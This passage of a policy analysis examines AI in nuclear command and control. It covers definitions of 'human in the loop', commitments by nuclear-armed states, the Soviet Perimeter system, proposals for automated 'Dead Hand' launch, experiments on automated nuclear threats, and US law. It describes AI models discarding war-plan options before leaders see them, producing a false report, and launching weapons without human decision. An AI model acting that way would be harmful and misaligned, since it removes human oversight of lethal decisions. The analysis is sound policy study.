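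McGuire draws the line much later. He calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" version of the goal, because AI could greatly improve warning. He reserves the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and he thinks keeping a human in charge of that step is worth a stressful few minutes for the president. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, takes a similar position for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but not to reduce human involvement in launch decisions. Their line is clear and would forbid very little of what analysts do now. It also would not stop a model from discarding the bunker option months before the president chooses.

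Regulating finished war plans would be more practical than regulating every tool used to make them. A proposed US ban on AI target selection would cover only one part of planning. The military could also require a named planner to recalculate the main estimates in each nuclear option without the model, and to list the options the model discarded and why. In the bunker example, a reviewer would then find the discarded attack, which had an 88% chance of success and 20,000 deaths, and could restore it as an option.

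This works less well for doctrine and for estimates of an adversary, which often have no number to recalculate. The military could have a second team write its own assessment without AI and compare the two. But the second team will have read many of the same articles, some of them written with the help of a language model.

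## What "human in the loop" means and which states have promised it

Governments' public promises are far more general than a rule about war plans. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared, in different words, that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Diplomats and analysts often shorten this to "human in the loop". Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what the phrase means or on how they may use AI in nuclear operations, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, last reviewed in July 2026.

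### In, on and out of the loop

The US Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012 under which a person is in the loop if a weapon needs "human operator selection and authorization" to engage a specific target. A person on the loop can stop an automated action, but the weapon can choose and attack a target without that person's input. If people are out of the loop, the system is fully automated.

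Having a human "in the loop" differs from having one "on the loop" when nobody acts. If a false warning arrives and the line to the president goes dead, a system with the president in the loop does not launch, but one with the president on the loop does, because nobody stopped it.

"Human control" is a looser term. Su and colleagues point out that one government may take it to mean a person in the loop, while another may mean a person on the loop or some other arrangement. "Meaningful human control" is meant to rule out control in name only, but it has no agreed definition either. The most detailed discussion comes from talks on autonomous conventional weapons, which states have held since 2014. According to a 2024 UN report on those talks, states think a person should have enough information about the system and the situation to comply with international law, and should be able to exercise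 judgement. The person should also be able to limit the system's tasks, its targets, and the duration, location and scale of its operation; change its objectives; and interrupt it or switch it off.

Part of this list can't apply to a ballistic missile, because nobody can call one back after launch, with or without AI, so control has to come earlier. Some American experts dislike "human in the loop" even for conventional weapons, because it suggests that someone steers the weapon all the way to impact. The Pentagon instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" for those weapons, a weaker requirement than the one it sets for nuclear use.

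### Six minutes and one recommendation

Suppose a leader has six minutes to respond to a warning. An AI system has merged the sensor data and written a single page that describes an attack and recommends one way to retaliate. The leader reads it, asks a question and approves the recommendation.

This leader is in the loop in the everyday sense, because the attack needed the leader's approval. That is less clear under a strict reading of the 2012 definition, since the machine selected the targets and the leader only authorised the attack. The leader's control was hardly meaningful by the standards of the UN list, because the leader could refuse but had no other option, and had little information that didn't come from the machine.

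How much the approval adds depends on how much the leader can check. Suppose each recommendation rests on ten factual claims, and in 5% of recommendations one of the ten is false and makes the advice wrong. The leader has time to check one claim, picks it at random and approves the recommendation unless the claim is false. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and the leader catches five. That leaves 45 wrong among the 995 approved, or 4.5%, compared with 5% if nobody checked. With a few hours, the leader's staff could check all ten claims and catch all 50 errors, but a person is in the loop in both cases.

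More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that the leader rejects a wrong one and *r* the chance that the leader rejects a right one. The share of wrong ones among those approved is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

If *c* and *r* are equal, this is *e*. Such a leader can't tell good advice from bad, so the advice they approve is no more reliable than the rest.

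But even this leader can prevent a disaster. Someone who refused half of all recommendations at random would halve the number of mistaken launches without being any better at recognizing a mistake. They would also refuse half of the justified launches, which a government that relies on prompt retaliation would see as a drawback. So when time is short, the strongest reason to keep a person in the loop is that they can delay a launch, either by hesitating or by deciding that even a real attack doesn't require an answer within six minutes. This has little to do with checking the machine's work.

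This protection disappears if the leader approves whatever the machine recommends. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, can both distort a decision even if the AI works as intended.

Some leaders would have much less than six minutes. In the May 2025 fighting, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time a person could do little more than accept or reject a machine's answer.

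### What each government has promised

A narrow commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it allows the machine-written page. A wide commitment also covers the actions that inform and execute that decision. The table shows which kind of commitment each of the main public texts makes, most of which the Arms Control Association has collected.

| Text | Date | What people are to control | Status | Scope |
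|---|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy | June 2022 | The country's nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | National strategy | Narrow |
| US, British and French paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper | Wide |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | The same actions, for decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration | Wide |
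| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation at a leaders' meeting | Narrow |
| Pakistan's reply to UN resolution 79/239 | 2024 or 2025 | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Statement of support for the principle | Narrow |
| Chinese white paper on arms control | November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | National policy paper | Narrow, though it may cover execution |
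| India's statement to the Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech by the foreign secretary | Narrow |
| Russia's report to the treaty conference | 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement is to be decisive | National report | Wide, but vague |
| US report to the treaty conference | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | National report | Wide |

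None of these texts is a treaty, and a new government could drop most of these promises by publishing a new policy. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The US Congress has also written a version of the principle into law.

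The American wording changed between 2022 and 2026. In the posture review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its report to the 2026 conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation. The new promise could even be wider, since it is no longer limited to critical actions.

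But the new text also leaves out "all actions". Suppose ten programs process the warning data one after another, and four of them are critical. The 2022 wording calls for a person at each of the four. Under the 2026 wording, the government could argue that one officer who reads the final output is enough. The 2026 text does include "in all cases", but so did the 2022 review, as Su and colleagues quote it. The phrase may also refer to every crisis rather than every step.

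The Biden–Xi statement is the only one in the table that the United States and China made together. Meeting in Peru, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrower than the one the United States had already made on its own. In its white paper a year later, China wrote that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This deals with weapons that might act without permission, but a warning model could also do harm by misleading a leader, without any unauthorised action.

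India's promise about "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" may cover planning as well as launch. An Indian cabinet committee reviews the readiness of the nuclear forces, the strategy for choosing targets and the procedures for each stage of alert, all of which involve such decisions. But the foreign secretary probably meant the decision to launch, since that is how other governments talk about the subject.

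Neither Israel nor North Korea seems to have made a comparable promise. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from either in October 2025, and the Arms Control Association's later list includes neither. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise in public how it would control them. It belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international group at whose meetings there have been calls for more study of AI in "high-stakes areas such as nuclear technology", but membership doesn't commit it to any rule on nuclear use.

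### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In October 2025, Su and colleagues also counted Russia among the countries without a clear position. In 2024, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, had said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He gave the reason that even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks had not been "fully studied and worked out". This reads as a judgement about the technology, which he could revise if the technology improved.

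In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia accepted human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the term has no clear definition in international law. It objected to "forms and degree of human involvement" and to words such as "predictability" and "explainability" for the same reason.

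Russia has a point, as the six-minute example shows. Two governments could both sign a promise of meaningful control, but only one might count the leader's approval as enough. The usual remedy is to define the term, but Russia has also argued that talks on rules for AI are premature because states lack a common understanding. If states can reach that understanding only by negotiating, waiting for it before they start talks will prevent any agreement. Some analysts suspect that Russia wants to keep its options open in case AI gives it a military advantage.

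Russia promised in its 2026 report that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. "Decisive role" isn't a defined legal term either, so it could include a person approving a machine's recommendation in six minutes.

### What states have agreed in larger groups

The United States first tried to get many countries to accept the principle of human control over nuclear use in its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. The draft contained a sentence on this, but officials from countries without nuclear weapons questioned it, and the United States left it out. According to Su and colleagues, these officials worried that promising to keep humans in charge of using nuclear weapons might make human use of them seem legitimate.

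A year later, the wide wording did appear in an international text, the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI (REAIM). It calls human control "especially crucial" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, which goes further than Pakistan's own statement to the United Nations. The next REAIM summit was in Spain in February 2026, but the Arms Control Association's July fact sheet still cites only the 2024 text.

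The General Assembly took up the subject in resolution 80/23 of December 2025. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru, in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, reports that the resolution calls for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems and would bar AI from starting a strike by itself. According to the site, none of the nuclear-armed states supported it, and the reason they gave was that vague language could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and its report doesn't give a vote count or identify which states voted against the resolution and which abstained.

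If the report is right, governments that had promised human control declined to endorse the principle in a General Assembly resolution written by other states. One possible reason is that a rule for "command systems" could cover warning and communications software that militaries already use, while most of the national promises concern only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution wouldn't have legally bound them in any case.

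Some 190 governments had another chance to agree on a text at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including, so AI was not the reason.

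By then the negotiators had already removed the passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews. The outcome document would therefore not have covered the subject even if the conference had adopted it. At the same conference, Russia submitted the report in which it promised that human judgement would be decisive. Russia was apparently willing to describe its own practice but not to accept a common text.

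### Whether the US–China talks cover nuclear command

After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. China's account of the meeting said "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls these steps confidence-building measures and notes that they have no enforcement or verification mechanism.

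There is no public sign that this dialogue has taken up nuclear command. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also mentioned the incident channel but not nuclear weapons.

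Experts outside government have asked for more. In September, a group of American and Chinese security specialists who meet unofficially urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders might then have minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked them. The incident channel could help if both sides used it to report such interference. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Sharing that news would help them interpret an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

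Nuclear command did come up in separate talks that included Russia. Chinese, Russian and US officials spent weeks preparing for a summit in Shenzhen, with AI in nuclear command as their main topic, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. They discussed rules against automated decisions on nuclear use. They also considered a ban on AI cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command, according to *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, an article by 최 (Choi) for the Korean news agency Newspim that relays the same report. Such a ban would have covered a threat to the informing steps, one that none of the promises in the table mentions. Russia was wary of formal limits.

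None of this appeared in the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, nor Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists AI among the declaration's subjects. The promised dialogue was still to come in December, judging by the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

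Trump and Xi reached some kind of understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

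If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding must cover a nuclear launch, since no military action is more "major", and it would go beyond the 2024 statement by also including conventional operations. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 sentence is still the clearest thing the two countries have put in writing about nuclear use.

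Before extending that sentence to "nuclear command", the two countries would have to agree on what the term includes. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from monitoring the situation to directing the forces. A ban on AI in nuclear command could therefore cover a warning satellite's data processing in one country but not the other.

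### How much the promises are worth

In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the main powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Five years later, seven nuclear-armed states have said something close to this, including rivals that agree on little else. Perry World House sees more room for cooperation on this issue than on many other nuclear or AI questions. It also expects an agreement to stay relevant for some years, because armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it.

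A promise can also be useful before anyone can enforce it. An officer who objects to an automated launch system can cite the government's own policy, and a government that wants such a system has to explain why it changed its mind. Even the narrow promise has this effect, and it secures the most valuable feature of the six-minute case, which is that there is no launch if the leader does nothing.

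The narrow promise forbids something that no government is publicly proposing. It would still allow a model to classify missile tracks, estimate what the enemy intends and write the recommendation, as long as a person approved the result. In the Chinese ship case, an analyst chose to use the chatbot and people prepared the boarding, so a promise to keep humans in the loop would not have stopped the false report.

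The wide promise is supposed to close this gap, but governments have not said which actions are "critical to informing" a decision. If Northrop's filter for satellite data performs as it did in its trial, it discards about 960 false tracks for every real launch. If each discard counts as critical, a person must approve it, and the filter is useless. If engineers only have to set the filter's threshold in advance and officers only have to be able to review its performance, the filter is acceptable, but so is almost any other software. The United States could keep its promise under either reading, and outsiders can't tell which one it uses.

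Saltini and Pan conclude that without a measurable limit on risk, these promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They propose that governments adopt a numerical target, as regulators of civil reactors do. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a limit of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year, however a state chooses to achieve this.

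To estimate the risk, analysts would follow an error through every safeguard. Suppose an AI system reports a nonexistent threat once in ten years. Other software fails to correct the error in 1 of 100 cases, officers who should check it against the original data miss it in 1 of 100 of those, and the leader orders a launch in 1 of 100 of the cases that remain. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year, which is exactly the limit. If the leader instead orders a launch whenever the officers miss the error, because they have all read the same machine-written page, the last factor becomes 1. The risk rises to 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, even though the number of people in the loop is the same.

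This describes the problem better than "human in the loop", but the numbers would be very hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year, so analysts would have to rely on estimates for each safeguard. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are weakest for human and organisational behavior, which determines whether the leader's approval is an effective safeguard. They argue that even a failed attempt would be useful, because it would show that a promise of human control can't guarantee safety.

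A numerical target also has a drawback that Saltini and Pan don't address. A fully automatic launch system could meet it on paper if its designers claimed a low enough error rate. A promise that a person must make the decision rules out such a system, whatever its designers claim. So it would be safer to add a target to the promise than to replace the promise with one.

As a more modest next step, Su and colleagues suggest that states work out how human oversight should apply to each nuclear function. States could start with a short list of actions that only a named person may take, such as declaring an attack confirmed or removing an option from those a leader will see. A model could still discard satellite tracks without an officer approving each one.

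## The case for letting a machine launch, and the replies

A list of actions that only a named person may take makes sense if people ought to decide on nuclear use. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject thinks they should, but a few strategists argue that a machine able to launch by itself would make nuclear war less likely. They reason that an enemy holds back from a nuclear attack only if it expects retaliation. A surprise attack could kill the leaders who would order retaliation or cut them off from their forces, and newer missiles leave those leaders less time to act. The strategists conclude that a system able to retaliate without a leader's order would deter enemies better.

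### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

The best-known case for letting a machine launch is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists. They argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could cut the president's time to decide to six minutes at most, and that an enemy could use them first to knock out parts of the command network. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the president's chosen response and direct the launch.

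The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" such a system and that AI is "no panacea". They note that a program can master Go by playing it repeatedly, but nuclear war allows no practice. They also list three alternatives: missiles carried by road and rail that would survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming, and missiles placed near an adversary's borders so that it is equally short of time. They say they care less about which option the United States picks than that it stops ignoring the shrinking time it has to respond. O’Brien (2019) replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?* that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

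### Problems with each premise

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. If an attacker would gain 1 unit from a first strike and lose 100 from retaliation, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. Leaders don't make this calculation, and a desperate one might accept terrible odds. But raising the chance from 95% to 100% should matter far less than raising it from zero to 5%, so an automatic system adds most to deterrence for a country whose enemy could hope to destroy all its forces.

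The United States has less need for a machine that can launch, because its submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and a flag officer in an airborne command post could direct them if the president were dead. Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders with letters of last resort, which are handwritten instructions from the prime minister to submarine commanders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) mention in *Delegating Destruction* that an officer given launch authority might use it without permission. They also note that leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as protection against an attack on the leadership, so the argument is stronger for a small arsenal than for the American one.

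Lowther and McGiffin concede that a sturdier second-strike force could deter an attack, but they object that relying on one would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. A faster launch wouldn't save most of those people, however, because the incoming missiles would still arrive. It could help only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

The six-minute figure comes from a RAND engineer's remark about hypersonic cruise missiles. At five times the speed of sound, such a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes, so the enemy would have to fire it from fairly close. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly at up to about 20 times the speed of sound, no faster than an ordinary long-range ballistic missile, but they are harder to track because they fly low and can turn. Stealthy cruise missiles shorten the warning because sensors may not detect them, but an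 automatic system connected to the same sensors wouldn't detect them either.

Automation could save time mainly in confirming an attack and deciding whether to launch, because sending the order already takes little time. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, includes one with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said that a launch decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the Soviet Union. Satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning, but the Soviets waited for radar to confirm an attack, which left about 14 minutes before the first impact. Korobushin thought this was enough even if the leadership took more than ten minutes to decide.

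Even if all the premises were true, an automatic system would have to prevent more wars than it started. Suppose the chance of a nuclear first strike is 1 in 1,000 per year and the system halves it. The total risk then falls only if the system launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. The limit is stricter when deterrence already works well. If submarines have already brought the chance of a first strike down to 1 in 100,000 per year, the limit is once in 200,000 years. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a mistaken launch to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, although the market recovered and a launched missile can't be recalled.

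### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, came online in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. In 2009, Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped develop it, gave Wired the fullest account of how it worked.

Perimeter worked only if a senior official switched it on in a crisis. Sensors for seismic shock, radiation and air pressure then monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

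The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man in the bunker with a launch button, while the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers. The officers could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, said in 1993 that many of those missiles could then fire automatically, so the officers in the bunker may have been the last people who could decide whether to launch.

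In this version the machine detected explosions, tested the links and transferred authority, while people switched it on and decided whether to launch. In December 1992 Korobushin described a more extreme system, in which a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets with "no need for anyone to push a button", although the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

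Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that his superiors had approved it but Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it, so it "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the interviewers that the automatic system existed. Both records are summaries written from notes. The accounts are mostly consistent if the Soviets built the rockets and the bunker but left out the automatic trigger, as Yarynich's version also implies. That is the most likely reading, but it means that an officer directly responsible for the control systems was wrong or was misunderstood.

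Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. Lowther and McGiffin's system would lack this advantage because it would respond to missiles in flight, before any explosion had confirmed the attack. They present this as an improvement because their system would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". But it would also be exposed to false alarms from satellites and radar.

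It is unclear whether Perimeter still works. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the Wired article, said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place but "on lower alert". General Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in those forces, has described it as improved and functioning, according to Lowther and McGiffin. But in 2018 he said that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Russian officers have a reason to want adversaries to believe the system works. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". They class it as a system of fixed rules, and there is no good public evidence that Russia has added machine learning.

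### An experiment with British voters and members of parliament

Perimeter was meant to retaliate against an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automatic system could also help an attacker deter a military response. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI launches automatically when early-warning systems detect a NATO missile or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the automatic system is on.

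The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it. They also asked about the risk of a launch by accident. Members of the public read one of the two versions, and the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated:

| Sample | Perceived chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
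|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% in both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Only the first study supports both parts of the theory, that automation makes a threat more believable and that it makes people back down. It also had the strongest wording, with a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override.

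The result for MPs matters most for policy and is the least secure. The nine-point gap among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten or eleven people. If automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers asked the MPs three main questions, and a strict correction for three tests would require a figure below 1.7%. Oddly, the MPs were also more willing to back down even though they didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or that they found it easier to justify retreating from one. The study didn't test either explanation.

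In the first study, automation did not make the public feel more threatened by Russia or more eager for military spending, contrary to Schwartz and Horowitz's predictions. A state that already intends to make a nuclear threat may therefore face little extra backlash for automating it. But 42 to 47% of that sample supported crossing the line. If NATO governments crossed it even 42% of the time, a leader who had truly given up control would launch nuclear weapons every time they did.

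### Why a state might bluff

A leader could get the benefit without that danger by announcing an automatic system and secretly keeping an off switch. The other side will suspect this, but the bluff can work even if they think it is probably a bluff. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 20% chance that Putin would carry out his threat and a 95% chance that a machine would. If NATO gives only a 30% chance that the machine is real, it should put the risk of a launch at 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20%, or 42.5%, which is more than double the risk it saw before the announcement.

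Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could back up the claim with a test, public statements or private messages. A test would show that a computer can launch a missile, but not that nobody can stop it. The experiment avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government might never get such confirmation, so it could give in to a bluff or, worse, dismiss a real system as a bluff.

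Secrecy causes the opposite problem, because a system nobody knows about can't deter anyone. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin say the United States did learn of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If Woolsey was really surprised, that knowledge can't have spread far in Washington.

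Even mentioning such a system can affect a crisis. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to a post in which Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that states may be tempted to automate launches to coerce other states, even though they consider it extremely dangerous. Russia's promise that human judgement will be decisive, made after the paper's experiment, would fit a bluff better than a real automatic system.

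### Could a machine judge better than a frightened person?

Another argument for automation, independent of deterrence, is that leaders in a nuclear crisis will be frightened and short of sleep, and a future system might make fewer mistakes. Lowther and McGiffin write that AI can weigh alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". The crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification under stress, which supports this argument, but Petrov is a counterexample. Fear also makes people hesitate, which is useful when most alarms are false.

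Nobody knows how often human leaders would launch a nuclear weapon by mistake. It hasn't happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be almost 4% per year. Comparing leaders with a machine would therefore require trials. The military could run the system beside its officers for years, unconnected to any weapon, and record what it would have done. If there were ten serious false alarms a year, it would take 300 years without an error to show that the system would launch on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Simulated crises would be faster. For a fair test, experienced officers would have to face the same cases under realistic pressure, and people outside the project would have to design them. Even then, the simulations would cover only situations that someone had thought of.

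A machine could also score higher on average and still make the mistakes that matter most. Suppose ten of 10,000 serious warnings are real attacks. A cautious leader who never launches on warning is wrong ten times. A machine that launches in response to all ten attacks and two false alarms is wrong twice, but it has started two nuclear wars. Surviving submarines could still retaliate after most of the leader's ten mistakes.

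Testing can show whether software correctly identified an attack, but not whether killing a million people is the right response to a single missile. Lowther and McGiffin would have the president make such choices in advance, but a president choosing in advance couldn't know whether the missile came from a rogue officer or whether the other side's leader was on the phone trying to explain.

If a machine proved better at recognising false alarms, the safest way to use it would be as a second key, able to block a launch but not to order one. Suppose a president would wrongly launch on 1 in 100 false alarms and the machine on 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the rate to 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the machine's rate alone. But it would also block more justified launches. An enemy who hacked the second key could also prevent retaliation, which is the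 danger an automatic system is supposed to remove.

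## US laws and policies on AI in nuclear command

There is little public US law against a machine that could launch nuclear weapons. In 2024, Congress adopted a statement of policy on the subject, and President Joe Biden's White House issued an actual prohibition. President Trump cancelled the prohibition in June 2026, and Congress has been debating a new one since.

How much a rule binds officials depends partly on who made it and partly on its wording. An act of Congress lasts until Congress changes it, but without Congress a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum and the defence secretary can rewrite a Pentagon directive. As long as a memorandum lasts, the word "prohibited" in it restrains officials more than "should not" in an act of Congress.

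### What section 1638 binds

The US Congress set out a policy on AI in nuclear command in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI could help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient so as to reduce collateral damage, and improve the modelling of weapons for stockpile stewardship. These uses span both nuclear science and nuclear command, and for all of them Congress asks for "particular care" that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

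The policy that follows is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Safeguards here are protections against a faulty or unauthorised launch, not the IAEA's inspections. Congress lists three things AI could damage: how the weapons function, the validation of orders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is a deliberate act, such as a crew member turning a key, that a person must take for the order to be carried out.

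The word "execution" places the required human act after the president's decision. If the leader with six minutes and a single machine-written recommendation approves it, and officers send the order and two crew members turn their keys, the principle is intact, even though a machine supplied everything the leader knew. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic system would violate the principle, because nobody would have to act between the attack and the launch. A classifier that accepted orders as "97% likely to be genuine" would also violate it, since crews now check for an exact match with sealed codes.

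Even for those two systems, section 1638 is a statement of policy, not a ban. American courts generally use such statements to interpret the rest of a law and don't treat them as commands. The section sets no penalty, spending limit or reporting duty, and it requires no official to check compliance. Someone who sued to enforce it would probably lose, if a court agreed to hear the case at all. But no president can rescind it alone, and it can make officials explain themselves. A Pentagon lawyer reviewing a plan for automatic launch would have to address it, and a senator could quote it at a hearing.

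### The prohibition that ended in June 2026

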